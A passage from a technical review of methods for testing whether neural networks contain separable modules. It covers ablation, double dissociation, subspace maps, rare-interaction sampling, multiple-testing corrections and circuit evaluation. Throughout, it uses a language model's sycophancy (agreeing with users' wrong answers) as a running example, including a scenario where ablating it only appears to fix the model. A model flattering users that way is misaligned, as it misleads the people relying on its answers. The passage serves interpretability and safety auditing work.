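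Three architectures learned these tasks, which gave 16 combinations of architecture, task and condition. In all 16, the subnetwork did significantly better on its own condition than on the other. In only 8 did removing the subnetwork hurt its own condition significantly more than the other. A double dissociation requires both of a task's subnetworks to pass this second test, and both did in two of the eight pairings of architecture and task. With only three networks for each version of a task, the tests had little power, so the other six pairings may also contain some separation.

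As a control, Lepori and colleagues masked the random weights of an untrained network and also found subnetworks that computed one condition and not the other. Finding a subnetwork that can do a job is therefore no evidence that the trained network uses it for that job. Ablation better distinguished trained from untrained networks. Removing the subnetworks from an untrained image network reduced performance to chance on every task, and in BERT-Small it often impaired the wrong condition.

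This control had fewer chances to produce a selective effect than the main experiment. For each trained network and condition, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings and kept the one with the most selective ablation effect on validation data. They reused these settings for the untrained networks instead of repeating the search. Testing on separate data prevents them from mistaking noise for an effect, but the results still describe the most favourable of 24 ways to find a subnetwork.

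The subnetworks also differed greatly in size. In one network trained on contact and number, the mask for contact kept about 8 million weights and the mask for number kept about 0.26 million. Across the networks trained on this task, removing the contact subnetwork had a selective effect, but removing the number subnetwork did not. Removing random sets of weights of the same sizes would show how much of this difference comes from size alone.

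Lepori and colleagues trained their networks without dropout, because dropout makes a network more robust to losing a subnetwork. Two networks may therefore divide a task in the same way but respond differently to ablation. Pretraining made the selective effects more reliable in the language models but had no clear benefit in the image networks.

### Importance and coherence

A double dissociation requires two named functions, but clustering algorithms produce unlabeled groups of neurons. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) developed statistics for such groups in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They call a group important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same input features. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

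If the group ranks first among the 20, its percentile p is 0.025, and if it ranks last, p is 0.975. For a network with n groups, they combine the percentiles into

−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ.

A group that ranks first contributes 3.7 to the sum, and one that ranks last contributes 0.03. If the groups were no different from random ones, the statistic's expected value would be 0.98. A few outstanding groups can raise it well above 0.98 even when most groups are ordinary, so Hod and colleagues also report how the typical group compares with the random average.

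The two measures sometimes disagree. In VGG-16, a large ImageNet classifier clustered by its weights, the importance statistic was 2.54, and removing a typical group reduced accuracy roughly one and a half times as much as removing a random group. In smaller VGG networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the statistic was 1.50, but removing a typical group reduced accuracy only about half as much as removing a random one. The clustering of these smaller networks had found a few crucial groups and many that hardly affected accuracy.

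The results of the coherence tests depended on the kind of feature. Hod and colleagues tested whether a group served particular classes by removing it, measuring the loss of accuracy on each class, and subtracting the smallest loss from the largest. If removing a group lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points on cats and 2 on ships, the group would score 38. The typical group scored lower than random groups in every network they tested this way, so the groups did not specialise in classes.

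Hod and colleagues also generated an image to excite each group as strongly as possible, reasoning that neurons with related jobs should respond to the same image. In the CIFAR-10 networks, groups found from correlated activity scored about twice as high as random groups. This result is partly circular, since neurons whose activity rises together are easy to excite together. Groups found from weights avoid this circularity, but their advantage was much smaller or absent. They recommend using these statistics to choose which groups to study more closely. An important and coherent group may still depend heavily on the others.

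### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

The masks and clusters divide a network into individual weights or neurons. Saha and colleagues allow more general divisions. They multiply the list of activations h by a matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

The first block is for function A, the second for function B, and the third for everything else. The method ablates A by setting z_A to zero and multiplying by Q⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. It uses three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last.

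- **Permutation.** Q only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- **Rotation.** The blocks can be any perpendicular subspaces.
- **Bounded linear map.** The blocks can also be subspaces that are not perpendicular, but there is a limit on how much more Q may stretch some directions than others.

The last kind matters when a network stores two quantities in directions that are not at right angles. Suppose two neurons have activations a + 0.6b and 0.8b. Later layers can recover b from the second neuron, and a by subtracting 0.75 times the second neuron from the first. Setting the second neuron to zero removes b, but the later layers then compute a + 0.6b instead of a. No rotation solves this, because the directions for a and b are not perpendicular. A linear map can use a and b as coordinates and set either to zero without changing the other.

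Saha and colleagues tested recurrent networks on two tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They found Q by training it together with two simple readouts, so that z_A contained enough information to perform one task and z_B enough to perform the other. They then ran each network on 500 new trials per task with either z_A or z_B set to zero at every time step.

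The table gives the double dissociation index. Softplus and tanh are the nonlinear functions of the networks' neurons. For the first row, neurons were assigned to tasks by how much their activity varies in each.

| Division | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, assigned by variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

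In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied mainly in one task, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. The last two rows show a substantial separation in the tanh networks, although earlier researchers had concluded from such percentages of single-task neurons that these networks were not modular. Every rotation is also a bounded linear map, so the best linear map for the softplus networks must score at least the 0.73 reached by a rotation. The search found only 0.70, so it can miss the best division, and a low score is therefore weak evidence against modularity.

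Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on a task in which a cue indicates whether to report the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Neurons and rotations both scored close to zero. With a linear map, removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% and on colour from 87% to 84%. Removing the colour subspace reduced accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion to 85%. The index is about 0.28. The highest possible score is about 0.37, because a network that guesses between two answers is still right half the time. Scores are therefore not directly comparable between tasks with different chance accuracy.

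Ablation is necessary because information can be present in a direction without the network depending on that direction. In the same networks, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal with an R² of 0.77, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

This weakens the results for vision and language models, which rely on retrieval. The vision test used images of 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles. Saha and colleagues found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in a "style" subspace and in a "content" subspace. With a linear map, neighbours that shared the image's style were 16 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace, and neighbours that shared its content were 5 times as common in the content subspace as in the style subspace. With a permutation, both ratios were close to 1. They found similar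 results for grammar and meaning in three language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

The paper's abstract describes these functions as dissociating "under subspace ablation", but the retrieval tests show only that each subspace contains more of one kind of information. They do not show that removing the content subspace would make a model worse at recognising objects without affecting its judgement of texture. Saha and colleagues call testing this a natural next step.

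### Whether a flexible search can create modules

The recurrent networks have 256 neurons, so Q contains 65,536 numbers. A search over that many numbers might produce a double dissociation in any network. Saha and colleagues address this possibility with several controls in their appendix.

The most convincing one uses tasks that share a computation. For example, one task compares two stimuli shown together, and another compares two stimuli separated by a delay, which also requires memory. For pairs of tasks like this, the best index at any setting was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. These tasks did not dissociate even though each has its own label as an input to the network, so isolating the labels can't by itself explain why the search separated other tasks.

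In the networks that report motion or colour, the learned maps averaged 0.26 in this set of comparisons. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01. These controls are easier to pass because neither kind of map contained useful information about the tasks. They show that flexibility alone does not explain the learned maps' average, but they do not show that a search guided by the right answers is unbiased.

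For the vision models, shuffling the labels for content and style brought the retrieval scores down to chance. In another control, Saha and colleagues used handwritten digits in different styles and tried to separate an image's exact content from its category. The exact content determines the category, so no true separation exists, and the method did not find one.

One part of the search does favour high scores, because every 100 rounds of training Saha and colleagues calculated a rough version of the index and saved the map if it was the best so far. The final test used new trials, which guards against a lucky result, but the score of 0.47 still comes from a division selected for being separable. Such a score can support the claim that some separable subspaces exist, but a claim about subspaces identified in another way, for example with a probe for sycophancy, needs its own ablation test.

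### From double dissociation to modules

Neuropsychologists have debated for decades whether a double dissociation implies separate modules. In one example, a patient with brain damage could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. A natural explanation is that each patient had lost a different module. In 1995 David Plaut published a counterexample, which *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes in detail.

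Plaut's network read 40 words by converting letters into features of meaning, and meaning into sounds. A separate set of "clean-up" units corrected errors in the meaning. Removing connections between the letters and the next layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Both types of word used both sets of connections, so neither set was a module for one type. Concrete words had more features of meaning and depended more on the clean-up units, while abstract words depended more on the direct route from letters to meaning.

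In the same year, Bullinaria and Nick Chater reported that double dissociations disappeared as they made simpler networks larger. Their networks learned regular items, which followed a common rule, and irregular ones. Each output neuron adds up contributions from the hidden neurons. In a small network, one contribution can be larger than the total, so losing a single neuron can reverse the output and produce a dissociation in either direction. With many more neurons, each contribution is small and the effects of damage average out. Only a single dissociation remained, in which damage impaired performance on irregular items more than on regular ones, which the networks had learned sooner and more securely.

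Bullinaria argues that Plaut's result is consistent with this finding, and that the disagreement is about whether to call Plaut's two damaged locations modules. This is partly right because the two locations have different roles, but those roles do not match the functions the experimenter measured. A researcher who inferred an "abstract word module" from this network would be wrong, and inferring a "sycophancy module" could be the same kind of mistake.

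Bullinaria later also produced a double dissociation in a fully distributed network. The network had 100 hidden neurons and learned 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones. The irregular items appeared about 30 times as often in training, which offset the advantage of regularity. Light damage then mostly affected the regular items, while heavier damage mostly affected the irregular ones. Bullinaria obtained the double dissociation by varying the amount of damage and whether it removed neurons or connections, without targeting any particular location.

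Bullinaria's use of two kinds of damage was important because the combination would get a positive double dissociation index. Suppose instead that two functions share one resource, and that a single kind of damage is applied to it at two severities. Light damage lowers the functions' accuracy by 10 and 30 points, and heavy damage lowers it by 80 and 60. Each lesion hurts a different function more, but the heavier lesion does more harm to both. The smaller intended drop (30) is therefore less than the larger unintended one (60), and the index is zero. The index is zero whenever both functions get steadily worse as the resource shrinks.

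A researcher can guard against such a result by removing both parts in the same way, varying how much of each is removed, and matching the test questions for difficulty. Removing random parts of equal size also helps, because in a distributed network this should produce much the same dissociations as removing the candidate parts.

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, objects more generally that two functions may share almost all their machinery and differ only in one tiny component each. Damage to those components can produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but the same digestive system handles both foods.

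The networks that report motion or colour partly fit this picture, because each function had its own subspace but also depended on the rest of the network. When Saha and colleagues removed z_rest, the block assigned to neither function, accuracy on both motion and colour fell from 87% to 72%. A developer trying to ablate sycophancy may remove only a small final component that turns an internal decision into sycophantic text. The model would then appear fixed, but further training might quickly restore the behaviour because most of the machinery behind it would remain.

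A double dissociation can arise even when two functions normally use exactly the same parts, if they have different backups. Chater gives the example of writing on a blackboard and picking fruit, which both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write well, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. In a network, compensation by later layers could produce the same pattern. Holding those layers at their original activations would help reveal the compensation by keeping the backups from becoming active.

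Chater concludes that double dissociation is unreliable as a general rule for discovering modules, although a particular dissociation can still rule out particular theories. Researchers can at least repeat an ablation in many ways on a neural network, which they can't do with a patient.

### Selective parts whose effects do not add

Even a perfect double dissociation does not show that the effects of two parts add, because the experiment never removes both together. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer in a recall test are 4 in the intact model, 4 without the deference part A and 0 without the recall part B. If the effects add, the log-odds should also be 0 without both. But A may also help the model copy an answer from elsewhere in the prompt when recall fails. If that help adds 2 to the log-odds, removing both parts gives −2, and the four-point difference is 4 − 4 − 0 + (−2) = −2.

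The interaction matters if recall later deteriorates. Removing A looks harmless while B works, so a developer might delete A to reduce sycophancy. If fine-tuning then damages B, the model will lose more of its ability to answer than ablating either one alone would suggest.

Additive effects do not imply a double dissociation either, as the earlier network with units f + s and f − s showed. A researcher can test both properties by also removing A and B together and measuring both functions again.

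## Error rates, sample sizes and controls

A test of modularity can wrongly classify two interacting groups of parts as independent, or two independent groups as interacting. The first error is usually worse for safety, because a developer may then remove or retrain one group, believing the other will be unaffected. Before relying on a test's result for a real model, a researcher should measure how often the test makes each error on cases where the answer is known.

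### An interaction that random sampling misses

Suppose a model's deference heads carry a distinctive signal when the user claims to be a doctor, and its recall heads carry one when the question concerns a drug dose. Each condition holds on 1% of prompts. The two groups' effects on the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer add exactly, except when both conditions hold, which raises the log-odds by a further 1.

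Let a be 1 if the first group's activations come from a doctor's prompt and 0 if they do not, and let b be 1 or 0 in the same way for drug doses. The interaction adds ab to the output, so a random four-point difference is

D = (a − a′)(b − b′).

The first factor is nonzero only if exactly one of the two donor prompts comes from a doctor, which has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. The second factor is nonzero with the same probability, so D is nonzero with probability 0.0198² = 0.00039, or about once in 2,550 differences.

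If each D has a 0.00039 chance of being nonzero, there is an 85% chance that every D is zero across 400 sets of four runs. The bootstrap interval would then be zero to zero, because resampling zeros produces only zeros. A 95% chance of at least one nonzero D requires about 7,600 differences (ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.00039)), or 30,600 runs. But a single nonzero D gives a very poor estimate of the interaction's frequency. An estimate with a relative standard error of 10% needs about 100 nonzero differences, and therefore about a million runs.

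If an interaction occurs only when two conditions with small probabilities p and q both hold, four-point differences need about 3/(pq) model runs for a 95% chance of detecting it. The same number of runs on random combinations would be just as likely to include a case where both conditions hold, so four-point differences have no advantage in finding rare interactions.

An average score would also make this interaction look negligible, because the interaction adds only about 0.0001 to the variance of the output. If the variance is otherwise 1, the cross-split share is about 0.01%, a quarter of the share that corresponded to Gao and Sun's floor. Even if the two conditions together raised the log-odds of agreeing by 10, enough to raise the probability from 0.7% to 99.3%, the share would be only about 1%. Yet a service that handles a million prompts a day would receive this combination about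 100 times a day.

The real number could be much higher, because the test draws the two conditions independently, but they are not independent in users' prompts. If a third of doctors' questions concern drug doses, the conditions occur together on 0.33% of prompts, 33 times as often as in the test.

### Targeted sampling and worst-case search

A researcher who already suspects these two conditions can choose doctors' prompts for half the donors in the first group and prompts about drug doses for half the donors in the second. D is then nonzero a quarter of the time, so 11 differences give a 95% chance of detecting the interaction.

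Importance sampling recovers the frequency under the original sampling by multiplying each result by its original probability divided by its new one. Every nonzero D involves, for each condition, one donor with it and one without it, so its weight is (0.01/0.5)² × (0.99/0.5)² = 0.00157. A quarter of the differences are nonzero, so the estimated frequency is 0.25 × 0.00157 = 0.00039, which is correct.

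When nobody knows which conditions to look for, an algorithm has to search for them. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token, for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

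The simpler search uses gradients to find input tokens that favour the target output, then samples those tokens more often. It treats each token's effect separately, so it can miss an output that occurs only when, for example, the last two tokens match. This makes it weakest on the cases that a test for interactions needs to find. The other search takes a random walk through whole inputs and can account for such combinations, but it still has to find an input that triggers the output.

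Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that such searches often find no trigger for the rarest outputs and return an estimate of zero. They instead divide a rare event into steps. If one in ten random sets of activations reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the sixth level has a probability of one in a million. Their method generates new activations at each level from a fitted model of typical activations, so its estimates depend on how well that model fits. It also needs a score that rises as the event gets closer, and an interaction that switches on abruptly may not provide one.

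Another method in their comparison tended to overestimate rare probabilities, and it could do better when they penalised underestimates heavily. Safety auditors might reasonably do the same, since missing an interaction is worse than reporting one that isn't there.

A worst-case search looks for the settings of the two groups that make D as large as possible, however rarely those settings occur. A single D above a given tolerance disproves the claim that the interaction always stays within that tolerance. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a better algorithm or a larger search budget might have found one. A large D can also mislead if it comes from a combination of activations that no prompt produces.

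Methods for producing rare behaviours on demand are still limited. *PosteriorBench* (2026) reports that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and fine-tuning the model on them. Because that baseline needs real examples, it cannot help with an interaction that nobody has seen.

Forecasting can extend results to samples larger than the one tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each query would produce an unwanted response. The highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could forecast them for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But an interaction between modules that is either fully present or absent may leave no trend to extrapolate.

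### Testing many pairs at once

Testing every pair of parts produces too many false alarms. A model with 1,024 attention heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B, has 523,776 pairs. If no pair interacted, a test at the 5% level would flag about 26,000 of them. If 1,000 pairs did interact and the test detected 80% of those, 97% of the flagged pairs would be false alarms.

Neuroscientists demonstrated this problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in emotional situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the story.

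The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 523,776 pairs, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0000001, and an estimate must be 5.3 standard errors from zero instead of 2. Keeping 80% power then takes almost five times as many prompts per pair. A p-value based on B random shuffles can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so reaching this threshold would take more than ten million shuffles for each pair.

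A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false findings among all findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the target rate, and accepts the first k findings. If q is 10% and the procedure accepts 500 of the 523,776 pairs, the cutoff is about 0.0001, and up to about 50 of the 500 are likely to be false.

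The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs valid p-values, which are hard to get for interactions in a trained model. In *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) generated datasets from ten functions with known interactions. Each dataset had 30 features, 10 of which affected the output. Neither Benjamini–Hochberg nor a stricter variant designed for dependent tests kept the false discovery rate at or below the 20% target.

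Chen and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations but no connection to the outcome. They also had to subtract each feature's own effect from the interaction scores, because the rate was too high without this step. Their method trains a model on the real and artificial features together, so it cannot test an existing language model as it stands.

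Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, avoided retraining the language model by fitting only a small classifier to its activations. The method tested sparse features, which are learned directions in activation space that are active on few inputs. A useless feature is equally likely to be more or less important than its knockoff, so the number of features that are less important than their knockoffs by a given margin estimates how many are more important by that margin through chance. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of 512 features as informative about whether a film review was positive.

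The 10% is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so it does not guarantee that at most 12 of these 129 features are false. Enkhbayar also tested associations with labels rather than interactions, and first discarded all but the 512 most active of 32,768 features. Such a filter could easily remove a feature for a rare condition, such as a doctor asking about a dose. Methods for testing a network's parts in bulk are still immature, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists them among those statisticians could develop.

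Corrections for multiple testing reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of each interaction. They therefore miss more real interactions and make the groups look more independent, so they don't make a claim of separation safer. For a proposed split, it is better to test once whether the total share of interaction across the split is within a tolerance. A researcher who tries many splits or many pairs of functions and reports those that pass does need a correction, because some may pass by chance and make the network look more modular than it is.

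When many tests are run, one can pass by chance. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) took features from six small language models and removed one kind of information at a time, such as how surprising each word was or where syntactic boundaries fell. Jia then measured how much worse the features predicted recordings of brain activity. Of 300 tests for a double dissociation, one passed. If each test had a 1 in 300 chance of passing by luck, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 63%.

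Jia did not accept the result, partly because even the intact features had not predicted the recordings better than the controls did, which made a drop in their predictive power hard to interpret. If the result had been reported without the other 299 tests, it might have looked like good evidence for two separate mechanisms.

### Separating the search from the test

Searching for a split is a form of multiple testing. Suppose 1,000 candidate splits all have a true cross-split share of 10%, and a researcher estimates each share with an independent error whose standard deviation is two percentage points. The lowest estimate will be about 3.5%, which would pass a tolerance of 5%. On new prompts, the estimate for that same split would be close to 10%.

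Testing the winning candidate on separate prompts solves this only if the researcher sets those prompts aside before the search begins and uses them once. The search includes every choice the researcher makes after seeing results, such as the output measure, the replacement values and the number of clusters. Wu and Hilton followed this rule by developing their methods on four kinds of input and testing the final versions on four others.

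The test prompts should also differ from the search prompts in whatever way the claim requires. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) identifies the connections that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to choose between singular and plural verbs. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the important connections overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A split that holds on one set of templates may therefore fail on another. To support a general claim about sycophancy, the researcher should reserve whole templates for the test, not just individual prompts.

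### Controls

| Control | Result if the test works | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Network with planted modules | The true split passes | Missing real modules |
| Network with planted interactions | The split fails | Missing real interactions |
| Untrained network | No sign of learned modules | Attributing to training what comes from the architecture, the inputs or the analysis |
| Random splits of equal size | They do worse than the proposed split | Mistaking weak interactions everywhere for a boundary between two groups |
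| New training runs and prompt sets | The verdict stays the same | Generalising from an accident |

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, planted modules by training one network on the combined data of three unrelated networks. Their clustering method recovered the three groups. When they added links between the three original networks and trained again, the method still recovered the groups almost correctly with up to seven links, but not with eight or more. That is good for a method that looks for groups, but a test of independence should reject the split with far fewer than seven links. Networks trained to keep functions or capabilities separate can serve as larger positive controls.

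An additivity test uses only the recorded outputs, so a researcher can plant an interaction in them without running the model again. In the example of doctors and drug doses, the researcher can choose two other conditions, add a known amount to every recorded output for which both hold, and repeat the analysis. Doing this for many pairs of conditions shows what proportion of planted interactions the test detects.

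Planted effects should be as small and as rare as the effects that matter. Jia's analysis detected an artificial signal, but the features carrying it predicted their targets with a score of 0.99, while the real features averaged about 0.02 or less on each of the three main sets of recordings. This control shows that the analysis can give a positive result, but not that it would detect a weak effect. A more realistic control, which matched one brain recording to another instead of to a language model, passed in one dataset and failed in a second.

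Untrained networks can produce convincing results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that classify film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model, and of 100 copies with random weights. The p-value is (k + 1)/101, where k is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. Much of the information these probes look for is already in the words and remains after a network with random weights processes them.

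If an untrained network also passes a test of modularity, training did not create the separation. The separation may still be real, and if the architecture makes two groups' effects add in the trained model, a developer can rely on that additivity. More specific controls randomise a single block, or randomly rotate one layer's activations to test whether a result depends on the particular neurons.

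The random splits used for comparison should match the proposed split in the size of their groups' effects on the output, as well as in the number of heads. Most randomly chosen heads may have almost no effect on the output, in which case they can hardly interact, and comparing the proposed split with them is uninformative. Suppose the proposed split has a cross-split share of 3%, and 19 matched random splits have shares between 2% and 4%. The heads then interact weakly everywhere, and the comparison gives no reason to single out these two groups as modules.

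A negative control can also be too strict. Jia compared the features' predictions with the best of eight controls, such as random features and shuffled words. The features' predictions beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but never beat both the baseline and the best control. If eight controls are equally useless and have independent errors, the best of them will on average score about 1.4 standard errors above their true level. Requiring predictions to beat the best control therefore protects well against false claims, but it will miss some small real effects.

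A claim about a training method needs evidence from several training runs. If a split passes in five out of five runs, the researcher can be 95% confident only that more than 55% of such runs would pass. Testing on new prompt sets matters even if the claim concerns only one trained model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that researchers who look for the parts responsible for a behaviour seldom report how stable their results are. Wu and colleagues checked the stability of their own results by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger set and comparing the connections identified from each sample.

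### What to report

A report of a modularity test should include:

- the model, the output measure, the parts, the replacement values and the source of the prompts
- how the researcher chose the split, and how many splits, measures and settings they tried
- the tolerance, the reason for it, and the estimated interaction with its confidence interval
- the number of independent questions and templates, as well as the number of runs
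- the smallest and rarest planted interaction that the test detects 95% of the time
- the largest interaction found by targeted search, and the size of that search
- any correction for multiple comparisons, and which error it limits
- the results of all controls and of all failed tests
- whether the claim concerns one model or a way of training models

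## What circuits and sparse features add as evidence

Much of the published research on the inside of language models studies circuits and sparse features, without using additivity tests or double dissociations. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. Sparse features are the rarely active directions in activation space that Enkhbayar tested. Other researchers map a known algorithm onto a network or divide its weights into simple pieces. Whether a "sycophancy circuit" or a "deference feature" is a sign that sycophancy has its own mechanism depends on what the researchers compared.

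| Evidence | Parts | What researchers compare | Does it measure interactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Heads, blocks of neurons and their connections | The circuit's output with the full model's | Only if they also test completeness |
| Mapped algorithm | Learned coordinates of the activations | The network's response to swapped values with the algorithm's | Only if they swap several variables together |
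| Sparse features | Learned directions | The sum of the features with the original activations | No |
| Weight components | Simple pieces of weight matrices | The partly ablated model's output with the original's | Only among pieces that seem not to matter for the input |

### How researchers find and score a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) explains that a search for a circuit starts with a clearly defined behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a score. One much-studied behaviour is completing a sentence about a war that lasted from 1973 to "19–". The score compares the probability of years after 73 with the probability of earlier years.

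The researcher then draws the network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and an edge joins two nodes if the output of one is an input to the other. To delete an edge, the researcher replaces the value it carries with the value from a similar prompt, such as one in which the war began in 1901. An automated search works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the result little. The edges that remain form the circuit.

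In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit on its own scores about the same as the full model.
- **Completeness.** The two still score about the same after the researcher removes any set of the circuit's components from both.
- **Minimality.** Every component of the circuit makes a difference, at least once some of the others are gone.

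Completeness limits the size of the four-point difference. Let M be the score of the full model and C the score of the circuit alone, and let M′ and C′ be the same scores after removing a set K of the circuit's components. The four-point difference between K and everything outside the circuit is M − M′ − C + C′. If C is within ε of M and C′ is within ε of M′, this difference is at most 2ε.

Faithfulness alone gives no such guarantee. In the earlier example, the early head adds 2 to the log-odds, and the later head adds 1.5 only when the early one is missing. A circuit containing only the early head is perfectly faithful, since it and the full model both score 2. But removing the early head leaves the full model with 1.5 and the circuit with 0, so the four-point difference is 2 − 1.5 − 2 + 0 = −1.5. A large circuit has too many subsets to check them all, so researchers can only sample subsets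 or search for ones that break the circuit.

Completeness is also stricter than additivity. If the rest of the network always adds 1 to the score, whatever the circuit does, the two have additive effects, but the circuit is incomplete.

Each of the three criteria concerns a single behaviour, so a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal for sycophancy even if all of its heads also help to recall facts. The heads in Pandey's study, which largely served both sycophancy and the detection of false statements, could belong to excellent circuits for each. An ablation test is needed to check whether a circuit serves only one behaviour.

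### Hypothesis tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms, so the right circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Three of the tests are strict:

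- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other equally often. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- **Independence.** After removal of the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then delete one of its edges.

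| Behaviour | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Computing how common a token is | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated phrase | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a description of computer code | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing which of two people receives something | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
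| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence, because a circuit passes if the data fail to reject the null hypothesis. With 20 prompts, a circuit that scored below the model on 14 of them would still pass the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often a bad circuit passes these tests. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest passes.

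Two more lenient tests compare the circuit with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. But both contained unnecessary edges. About half the edges could be removed from the circuit for years, and about 20% from the one for recipients, with little loss of faithfulness.

The other test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the network. But for both GPT-2 circuits, replacing every activation with values from the altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. When only the circuit's were replaced, the remaining components evidently pushed the score further from its original value. The damage from removing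 a circuit therefore partly reflects what the rest of the network does without it. Shi and colleagues conclude that this measure is not enough to judge a circuit.

A circuit can change with the prompts, as it did between Wu and colleagues' two groups of sentence templates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also examines the effects of varying the inputs and the level of detail at which circuits are evaluated. If a circuit for one behaviour can change almost entirely between templates, little overlap between the circuits for two behaviours is poor evidence of separate modules. The researcher should first measure how much two circuits for the same behaviour overlap on different prompts.

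### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even on a fixed set of prompts, a behaviour may have more than one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, making it small enough to check every possible circuit.

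They found 85 different circuits that each gave the right answer every time on their own. When they tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

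As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

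Suppose sycophancy and recall each have 85 sufficient circuits, which gives 7,225 possible pairs with one circuit for each behaviour. The two circuits may share no components in some pairs and most of their components in others, so the verdict on whether the behaviours use separate modules would depend on which pair a researcher found. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve this problem, because Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for sparsity could not narrow the candidates to one explanation.

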